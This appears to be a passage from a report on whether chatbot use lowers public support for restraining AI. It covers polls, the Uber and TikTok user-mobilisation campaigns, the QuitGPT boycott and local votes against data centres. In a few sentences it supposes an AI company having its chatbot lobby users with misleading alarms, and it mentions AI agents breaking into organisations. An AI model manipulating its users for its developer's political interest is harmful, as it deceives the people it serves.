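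*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses separate scales for support for slowing AI and support for bans. The first includes items such as support for public campaigns to slow AI down. The second includes support for a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. A respondent could easily score high on the first scale and low on the second.

### What a total can't tell us about users

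The totals in these polls don't establish whether most chatbot users want slower AI. In Pew's February survey, 51 percent of adults did not use chatbots and 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly. Anywhere from about a quarter of users to all of them could have said so. The low figure assumes that every non-user said so, which leaves 12 of the 63 points to come from the 49 percent of adults who used chatbots (12 ÷ 49).

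The trend over time is no more conclusive. Using AI might make each new user slightly more favourable to AI while news about lost jobs or rogue AI agents makes everyone less favourable, leaving the average almost unchanged. Pollsters have to report users' answers separately to show what users think.

### The 2023 poll on a pause

Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) asked 2,203 adults whether they supported or opposed "a pause on the development of advanced AI" and how often they had used applications such as ChatGPT in the past month. The poll ran from 3 to 6 April 2023, less than two weeks after the open letter that asked for a six-month halt.

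| Use in the past month | People | Support | Oppose | No opinion | Support among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least weekly | 355 | 64% | 28% | 8% | 69% |
| Less often | 377 | 63% | 27% | 11% | 70% |
| Never | 1,471 | 52% | 18% | 30% | 75% |

Users were more likely than non-users both to support a pause and to oppose one, because far fewer of them were undecided. Among people with an opinion, support was about six points higher for non-users, a difference that was barely statistically significant. This fits a weak version of the third premise, that private benefits lower people's support for restraint. Even so, weekly users supported a pause by more than two to one.

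Half of these early weekly users had heard a lot about artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task a person can), compared with 7 percent of non-users. Among everyone who had heard at least something about it or about AI surpassing human intelligence, 65 percent supported a pause, almost exactly the share among weekly users. Weekly users may therefore have supported a pause because they followed the news about AI rather than because they used it.

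The questionnaire may also have raised support. In an earlier question, all respondents read that well-known people in the technology industry, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, had called for a pause until the risks were manageable. Because everyone read this, it casts more doubt on the level of support than on the difference between the groups. The survey's date is a larger problem, because only 16 percent of respondents used AI every week at the time. People who have since come to rely on it at work may feel differently about a pause.

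### Regular users in Britain

A newer study finds a much larger gap, though on a different question. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 (chatbots will create more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). People who used chatbots at least weekly scored 18.9 points higher than everyone else, after adjustment for age, gender, education and political orientation. The overall average was 56.7, which puts regular users at about 63 and the rest at about 44, on opposite sides of the midpoint.

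Regular users were also less likely to say they were worried about the risks. Enock and Margetts give an odds ratio of 0.35, meaning that the ratio of worried to unworried people was about a third as high among regular users as among everyone else. Seventy percent of the whole sample were worried, which very roughly implies 63 percent of regular users and 83 percent of the others. A similar calculation suggests that nearly nine in ten regular users were enthusiastic about the benefits, so at least half must have been both enthusiastic and worried.

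The sample came from the website Prolific, as in the willingness-to-accept surveys, and 93 percent of participants had tried a chatbot. The few who hadn't may be unusually hostile to AI, which would widen the gap between users and non-users. In the Dutch survey on health questions, perceived risk did not differ significantly between the two groups. Enock and Margetts did not ask about slowing AI, and someone who expects more benefit than harm may still want developers to take longer.

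### Use and support for regulation

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, came closer to asking about restraint. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 American adults about AI that could have experiences such as pleasure or pain. Thirty-one percent agreed that governments should ban such systems and 41 percent disagreed. Heavier users of generative AI were more opposed to a ban, even after the researchers controlled for other characteristics.

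This supports the third premise, but it concerns an unusual kind of restraint. A ban on AI that can suffer would protect the AI as well as people, and users would lose nothing unless their chatbots turned out to be conscious. Frequent users may also have seen enough mistakes to find the idea of AI suffering far-fetched. In the same survey, 66 percent of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, so opposing a ban did not mean opposing every limit.

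Studies of support for AI regulation in general have more often measured people's knowledge of AI than their use of it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulation was higher among people who knew more about AI and among those who saw it as a high risk. Their statistical model did not include AI use. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany that recorded whether they had read about AI or discussed it with friends, but not whether they used it. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate.

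The Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that Americans who knew more about current AI were more likely to want stronger regulation. The institute campaigns for such regulation, but its result agrees with Lundgren and Tallberg's. Quinnipiac's figures suggest that knowledge makes people both more excited and more worried. Of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 44 percent were excited about it and 50 percent were very concerned, compared with 12 and 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything.

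### Young adults

Young adults use AI the most but are also the most sceptical about its future, the opposite of what one would expect if private benefits made people less willing to restrain AI. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026) reports that most adults under 30 in Pew's February survey use chatbots, and that 48 percent of this age group expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 39 percent of people aged 30 to 49 and 37 percent of those aged 50 or over.

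Other surveys show smaller differences. In Quinnipiac's poll, 55 percent of the youngest generation expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, the same share as among all adults. The Pew Research Center (2026) reported in June that young adults were as concerned as people in their thirties and forties and people aged 65 or over. CBS News also found that views were not closely related to age. None of these results suggests that heavy use has made young people complacent.

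Young adults used to be less cautious than older adults about the speed of AI. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll on whether businesses should get AI right even if that slows progress. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives the AP-NORC poll's results by age group.

| Poll | Answer | Youngest group | Older group |
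|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, April 2023 | Support a pause | 49% (18–34) | 67% (65 and over) |
| The Daily Beast, May 2025 | Get AI right, even if slower | 74% (Gen Z) | 91% (Boomers) |
| Pointer, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) |

The reversal may not be real, because the three questions differ. If it were real, it would count against the third premise, because young people turned against AI's pace during the years in which they took up chatbots. As recently as January 2026, Fox News still found voters aged 65 and over more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. Either young people changed their minds within the next eight months, during which AI agents broke into several organisations, or they object more to the development of AI than to its use.

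The AP-NORC figure also implies a minimum share of young chatbot users who think AI is developing too fast. *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that 66 percent of adults under 30 use chatbots. If 70 percent of the same age group think AI is developing too fast, then at least 36 percent must belong to both groups (66 + 70 − 100), which is 55 percent of the young users. The two figures come from different surveys seven months apart, and estimates for a single age group can be several points off, so the true minimum might be below half. If more young adults use chatbots now than in February, the minimum would be higher.

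Age is an imperfect test because young people differ from older ones in more than their use of AI. Many are looking for a first job, and 81 percent of Quinnipiac's youngest respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 66 percent of Boomers. Enock and Margetts' results are consistent with such differences, since among people who used chatbots equally regularly, older ones were slightly more positive and less worried. Young chatbot users could also be more favourable to AI than young non-users, even though young people overall are gloomy about it.

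Differences between income groups, unlike those between age groups, fit the third premise. In Quinnipiac's poll, 62 percent of workers in households earning over $200,000 used AI in their jobs, and 52 percent of adults in such households expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. In households earning under $50,000, the figures were 11 and 26 percent. But wealthier people may expect to benefit from new technology whether or not they use it.

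### Effects on oneself and on society

People are more likely to expect AI to harm society than to harm them personally. In Pew's February survey, 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society, and 31 percent expected a negative effect on themselves. Quinnipiac found that 70 percent of adults expected fewer job opportunities, while 30 percent of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. CBS News reports that more workers thought AI would make their jobs easier than harder, though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall.

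AI use can't explain much of the difference between people's personal and social expectations of AI. If the difference arose because users notice their own benefits and don't assume that society shares them, it should be largest among the young, who use AI most. It is only slightly larger for adults under 30, at 11 percentage points (48 minus 37), than for both older groups, at 9 points. People tend to be more hopeful about their own lives than about their country on many subjects, including the economy, and AI may be no different.

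People who benefit from AI can still judge it by what it does to others. In the Fox News poll, only 20 percent of voters said AI had harmed them personally, but 60 percent thought its use was moving too fast. At least 40 percent therefore held that view without reporting personal harm. Similarly, around 1980, the political scientists Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found that Americans' votes followed their opinion of the national economy more closely than their own finances. If attitudes to AI work the same way, saving an hour on a report with AI will do little to change a user's opinion of a pause in its development.

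### Which way the influence runs

The finding that regular users like AI more has three possible explanations. Using a chatbot may improve people's opinion of AI, as the third premise assumes. People who already distrust AI may avoid it, in which case the benefits have not changed anyone's mind. Or another factor, such as enthusiasm for gadgets or a job that suits AI, may lead people both to use chatbots and to think well of them.

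The British regression partly rules out the third kind of explanation by comparing people of similar age, gender, education and politics. It can't adjust for enthusiasm that the researchers didn't measure, and it can't show whether use or opinion came first.

Researchers could better distinguish whether distrust keeps people from using AI or use changes their opinions by interviewing the same people repeatedly. If distrust keeps people away, future users should already view AI more favourably than others before they start. If use changes opinions, new users' views should improve afterwards relative to those of people who still don't use AI. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could make this comparison. But an improvement might have another cause, such as a new job that requires AI and also pays better.

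An experiment would avoid this difficulty. Researchers could recruit non-users, give a random half of them a free subscription and some lessons, and six months later ask everyone about a pause. They could also recruit regular users and pay a random half of them to stop for a month. Economists did this with Facebook in 2018, paying Americans to deactivate their accounts for four weeks and comparing them with people who kept theirs.

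Even if AI use caused the entire British gap, its effect on national opinion would be modest. If the share of regular users rose by 16 percentage points, the average would move by about 3 points on the 100-point scale (0.16 × 18.9), which a single alarming news story could offset.

### How much the opinion is worth

A majority can want slower AI without caring enough to vote on it. Labow's account of the AP-NORC poll does not give the number of people who would vote on it. Those who would may have trouble choosing a party, since 23 percent of respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither could do a good job. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quotes Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to create assignments. She is frustrated by President Trump's opposition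 to regulation and doubts that the Democrats would do better. Using AI has evidently not made her oppose restraint, but she has no obvious way to vote for it.

Most of these polls also don't make respondents give anything up. In the Axios Harris poll, 77 percent preferred companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, but the alternative was to rush and risk mistakes, which few people would choose. Support for slowing down falls when it might benefit a rival country. When Public First asked Americans to choose, 43 percent preferred staying at the technological frontier and 35 percent preferred developing AI responsibly even if countries such as China took the lead. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, the Politico poll found 44 percent for a pause and 40 percent against, and nearly half thought the United States must keep its lead even at some risk.

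This resembles opinion on the nuclear freeze, which majorities supported in general but not if it would leave the Soviet Union ahead. In both cases, support falls when people expect a loss of national security or economic strength, which would affect everyone, including people who never use a chatbot.

The polls have not tested users' willingness to accept personal losses in the same way. A pollster could ask chatbot users whether they would support a pause if it meant going two years without a better version of their chatbot, or paying $5 more a month for their subscription.

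## How users of a product enter the political fight over it

Users can obstruct restraint without changing anyone's opinion if they protest and the people who favour restraint do not. In 2015 Uber rallied its New York customers against a cap on its growth, and the city backed down within days. When TikTok tried the same with Congress in 2024, a committee voted 50 to 0 against it that afternoon. Users can also turn against a company, as some did in a 2026 boycott of ChatGPT. But the AI opponents who have had the most success in public votes have fought data centres, which residents can reject without losing access to chatbots.

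### Why most people do nothing

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to act on a shared interest because each member benefits whether or not she helps, as with national defence.

Suppose a law would make chatbots worse, at a cost of $10 a month to each of 100 million users, or $1 billion a month in total. If one user's phone call has a one-in-a-million chance of stopping the law, the call is worth only a thousandth of a cent a month to her, too little to justify ten minutes on hold. A supporter of the law has the same problem. Even if she values the extra safety at $1,000, a call with the same chance of success is worth only a tenth of a cent to her.

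Some people call lawmakers anyway, because they are angry or because calling takes almost no effort. Defenders of a product have an advantage on both counts. A user notices at once when her app stops working and knows whom to blame, while nobody can point to the disaster that a safety law prevented. The company also has a lot of money at stake, can reach all its users at once, and can let them contact lawmakers with a tap instead of ten minutes on hold.

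Supporters of AI restraint have no organiser with that reach. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted by the Los Angeles Times, worries that self-driving trucks will take his job, but says "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Groups whose members each have more at stake do organise. Waging Nonviolence cites Hollywood's writers and actors, who went on strike in 2023 partly to stop studios from replacing them with AI scripts and digital replicas. Users sometimes organise without a company's help too, as those protesting the loss of GPT-4o did, but those users were unusually attached to the model.

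### Uber's customers in New York

In the summer of 2015, Mayor Bill de Blasio and the New York City Council planned to limit the growth of Uber and similar companies while the city studied traffic congestion. Uber already had 25,000 cars in the city, compared with 13,000 taxis, according to *Battle between NY mayor, Uber heats up on eve of vote* (Lemire, 2015). *Tusk Strategies' Campaign for Uber in New York City* (2016), a business school case study, reports that the proposed limit was 1 percent a year and that Uber hired a political consultant, Bradley Tusk, to mobilise riders and drivers against it.

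Uber began running television advertisements on 14 July. WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* (2015) reports that they presented the cap as harmful to people who weren't white. Two days later Uber added a "De Blasio's Uber" view to its app, which showed long waits or no cars at all. In the accompanying message, quoted in The Washington Times (2015), Uber told customers to email the mayor and the council. On 22 July, with a council vote imminent, the city dropped the cap in return for data from Uber and a study of traffic.

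The app exaggerated what riders stood to lose, because the cap would have left every existing Uber car on the road. But the service might have become worse. WNYC reported that Uber had 2 million members in the city and was adding 25,000 a week. If membership had kept growing at that rate for a year while the fleet grew by only 201 cars, the increase that Quartz says Uber predicted, the number of members per car would have risen from 80 to about 131. An AI company could similarly portray a pause as the loss of a service that would remain available.

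Riders weren't the only reason Uber won. Governor Andrew Cuomo sided with the company, and Uber told voters that the cap would cost 10,000 jobs. It also accused Mayor de Blasio of repaying the taxi industry, which had given his 2013 campaign more than $500,000, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Gothamist (2015). Still, Uber's campaign seems to have hurt de Blasio. One of his aides blamed it for much of his fall in a poll soon afterwards, according to Fortune (2015).

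In April 2015, Uber emailed customers across California asking them to sign a petition against a bill that would require drug tests and fingerprinting for drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber mobilizes customers to channel its message* (2015).

Opposition from Uber's customers delayed New York's restriction on ride-hailing cars by three years. In August 2018 the council froze new licences for most of these cars, although Uber again urged customers to object. By then the city had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles, up from about 63,000 in 2015, and several drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves.

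### TikTok asks its users to call Congress

On 5 March 2024, members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell its video app, TikTok, or lose access to American app stores. ByteDance would have 165 days to sell, according to Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024).

Two days later, on the morning of a committee vote, many American users opened TikTok and saw a message asking them to "stop a TikTok shutdown". A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), which deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cites a press account of how the message worked. Its only button said "Call Now", and users who didn't want to call had to close and reopen the app. Those who pressed the button entered their postal code and got their representative's telephone number.

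TikTok's prompt to call Congress blocked the app, but most users were still unwilling to call. Some congressional offices received as many as 50 calls, according to Semafor, and one caller threatened suicide. If all 435 House offices had received 50, that would have been about one call for every 8,000 of the 170 million American users TikTok claimed.

The committee approved the bill unanimously that afternoon. Its chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, said the calls had only exposed how far TikTok could manipulate people, according to Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails*. The bill's sponsors called the message "a blatant pressure campaign to intimidate members" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Issue Statement on TikTok's Intimidation Campaign* (2024). They also objected that the message described a forced sale as a ban.

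The TikTok bill already had wide support in both parties, so it might have passed unanimously without the calls. But mobilizing users suited Uber much better than TikTok. New York's councillors were worried about traffic, and angry riders didn't confirm that worry. Members of Congress feared that a Chinese-owned app could influence Americans, and TikTok showed that it could by getting its users to call. Many of the callers also seem to have been children, who couldn't vote.

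TikTok appealed to its users again after the House passed the bill on 13 March, this time asking them to call their senators, as NTD's *TikTok Urges Users to Call Congress After House Passes Bill* (2024) reports. The Senate passed the bill in April, and President Joe Biden signed it the next day.

### The shutdown and what followed

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok shut down in the United States the following evening, a few hours before the deadline, and told users that President-elect Donald Trump had promised to work on a solution. Hundreds of thousands of people had already joined RedNote, another Chinese app. TikTok came back the next day, after Trump said he would delay the ban.

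Trump then postponed enforcement of the TikTok law several times. The law had allowed only one extension, of 90 days, according to a Fox News report quoted in Movieguide's *How Americans’ Feelings About TikTok Ban Changed*. In January 2026, TikTok put its American business into a new venture with mostly non-Chinese investors. Users kept the app, and Congress got roughly the change of ownership it had asked for, a year late.

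Users may have helped delay the TikTok ban as voters, rather than by calling Congress. Trump had tried to ban the app himself in 2020, but by 2024 he had millions of followers there and believed it had helped him with young voters. He may also have had other motives, since a major Republican donor held a large stake in ByteDance.

The TikTok shutdown barely changed public opinion on a government ban. Pew Research Center's *8 facts about Americans and TikTok* (2026) reports four surveys on the question, the last about six weeks after the shutdown.

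| Survey | Support a ban | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| October 2023 | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| August 2024 | 32% | 28% | 39% |
| February–March 2025 | 34% | 32% | 33% |

Most of the decline in support for a TikTok ban came before the company asked users to call Congress in 2024. Measured support also depends on how the question is worded. In 2024 YouGov found 49 percent in favour of a ban that would apply only if the Chinese owners refused to sell.

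### How much use predicts opposition

TikTok users were much more likely than non-users to oppose a ban. Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025), based on a survey of 5,123 adults, reports that 12 percent of users supported a ban, compared with 45 percent of non-users. In a March 2023 survey reported by Advocate Channel, 56 percent of users and 11 percent of non-users opposed one. Age doesn't fully explain the gap, since YouGov found that using the app also mattered.

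This strongly supports the third premise, that private benefits lower people's support for restraint, though some of the gap must come from people who avoid TikTok because they distrust it. But in the 2023 poll on an AI pause, weekly AI users were more likely than non-users to favour the pause. The obvious difference is that only the TikTok ban would have taken the product away.

The growth in TikTok's audience accounts for little of the fall in support for a ban. The share of adults using the app rose from 33 to 37 percent between 2023 and 2025. Support differs by 33 points between users and non-users, so a four-point rise in use would lower national support by only about 1.3 points. Support fell by 16 points, and it fell among both users and non-users.

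Users also opposed a ban for reasons besides their own enjoyment. Among users who opposed one, 76 percent said a major reason was the information and entertainment TikTok provides, and 74 percent said a ban would restrict free speech. Non-users who opposed a ban cited free speech just as often, but only 37 percent cited information and entertainment. People who wish a product didn't exist also don't always support a law against it. A third of the TikTok users in the experiment on students said they would prefer a world without the app, far more than the share of users who told Pew they wanted a ban.

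### What an AI company could ask of its users

ChatGPT has many more users than Uber or TikTok had, and a chatbot could write each user's letter to Congress. A misleading message such as "Congress wants to take away your chatbot" might work best, because it would alarm more people than an accurate warning that the next version might arrive late.

But an AI company would risk repeating TikTok's mistake. Supporters of AI restraint often worry that AI companies have too much power, and a chatbot that lobbied its own users would give them a vivid example. Some users might also call their representatives to ask for tighter rules.

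AI's backers also have influence through political donations, which don't depend on whether users would miss AI products. Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates in the 2026 midterm elections, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

### Boycotts

Consumers don't buy nuclear weapons, so campaigners against them boycotted a weapons manufacturer's other products. In 1986 the American group INFACT asked consumers to stop buying General Electric's light bulbs and appliances until the company gave up nuclear weapons work. General Electric agreed to sell its aerospace division in 1992, and INFACT claimed victory, but by then the Cold War had ended and other companies were also leaving the defence business.

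AI campaigners can target the product itself. A group of mostly young, left-leaning activists started QuitGPT in late January 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. They objected to the $12.5 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each donated to a pro-Trump political fund, and to the immigration authorities' use of a recruitment tool based on an OpenAI model. According to *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers want OpenAI to end its political donations and to refuse work on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Meeting these demands would not stop OpenAI from training more powerful models.

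The ChatGPT boycott grew quickly after 28 February. Anthropic had refused to supply the US military without legal guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI made its own deal with the military within hours of Anthropic's talks breaking down. *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (Dagens, 2026) had reported the campaign's figure of 700,000 in February. The figure was 1.5 million by 2 March, according to *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026), and four million by June, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

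These QuitGPT figures include people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). *Raving Against the Machine* nevertheless credits the campaign with more than four million cancellations.

### What the boycott changed

App data show a real but modest reaction. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower. American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 percent in one day. The number of daily users fell by 13 percent that Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, but was only 2 percent below the previous week's level, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily American downloads for the first time on 2 March, though ChatGPT's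 mobile audience was still 60 times as large.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimates that OpenAI would lose $120 million a year if 10 million users left and 5 percent of them had been paying $20 a month. That is 0.4 percent of a revenue target of about $30 billion. The estimate may be too low, since the campaign aimed at subscribers. If all four million people in QuitGPT's June figure had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, the loss would have been $960 million a year, or about 3 percent of the target. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's weekly audience grew by about a third between March and December.

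ChatGPT subscribers were more likely to leave if they had also paid for Claude. YipitData tracked customers through emailed receipts from December 2025 to June 2026. Of those who had paid only for ChatGPT, 80.4 percent still subscribed to it after six months, compared with 72.5 percent of those who had paid for both. About a quarter of the people who had paid for both kept only Claude, and 5 percent kept only ChatGPT. But this group made up less than 6 percent of the panel, and some may simply have preferred Claude.

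Claude's growth had other causes too. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) reports new subscriptions rose most steeply from late January through February, so the surge began before OpenAI's military deal. It also credits new products and viral marketing.

QuitGPT made leaving easy by recommending Claude and Google's Gemini. The surveys of AI's value suggested that most users don't much mind which chatbot they have, so people who join a boycott can punish one company without giving up much. But this does little to slow AI, because a subscriber who moves from ChatGPT to Claude sends her $20 to another company building frontier models.

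### Data centres

Data centres house the computers that train and run AI models. People living near one may face noise, heavy water use and higher electricity bills, but they could use ChatGPT just as easily if the data centre were in another state. They are in much the same position as the Austrians in Vorarlberg who fought a Swiss reactor across the border. Residents are also easier to organise than the users or supporters in Olson's large groups, because there are fewer of them, each has more at stake, and a small town's council may listen to a few hundred people.

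Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in that quarter, according to Fortune (2026). The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) puts the total value of projects blocked or delayed in 2025 at $156 billion. A delayed project may still go ahead, so these dollar totals overstate what opponents have stopped.

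On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which turned down a requirement for extra public review. Other counts differ slightly. Mother Jones reports that 77 percent of voters across the measures rejected data centre development.

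Ohio had the most ballot measures on data centres. In Perry, 87 percent voted for restrictions, and in Trenton, 80 percent voted to prohibit data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Voters in Piqua banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

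The industry had far more money than its opponents. Data Center Resistance, one of those opponents, told Mother Jones that companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. But unlike Uber, the companies couldn't show residents a service they would lose. They promised jobs, investment and tax revenue instead, but many people who were worried about their electricity bills were not persuaded.

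People can vote against a data centre without wanting to slow AI. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told WOWO that she does not oppose AI in general. In an NBC exit poll cited in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't show how many voters cared about AI itself.

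The new limits may also have little effect on existing plans. Projects in Ohio that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead, according to WVXU. The National Law Review notes that many of the measures cover only projects above a certain size or last only for a limited time, and that data centres already operating may be able to charge higher rents because they face less new competition.

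Ohio campaigners hope to put a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts on the ballot in 2027. Even if it passed, Ohioans could go on using chatbots that run on computers elsewhere. But if enough places refused new data centres, chatbot users everywhere could feel the same effects as under a freeze on chips, and the companies could point to what those users had lost.
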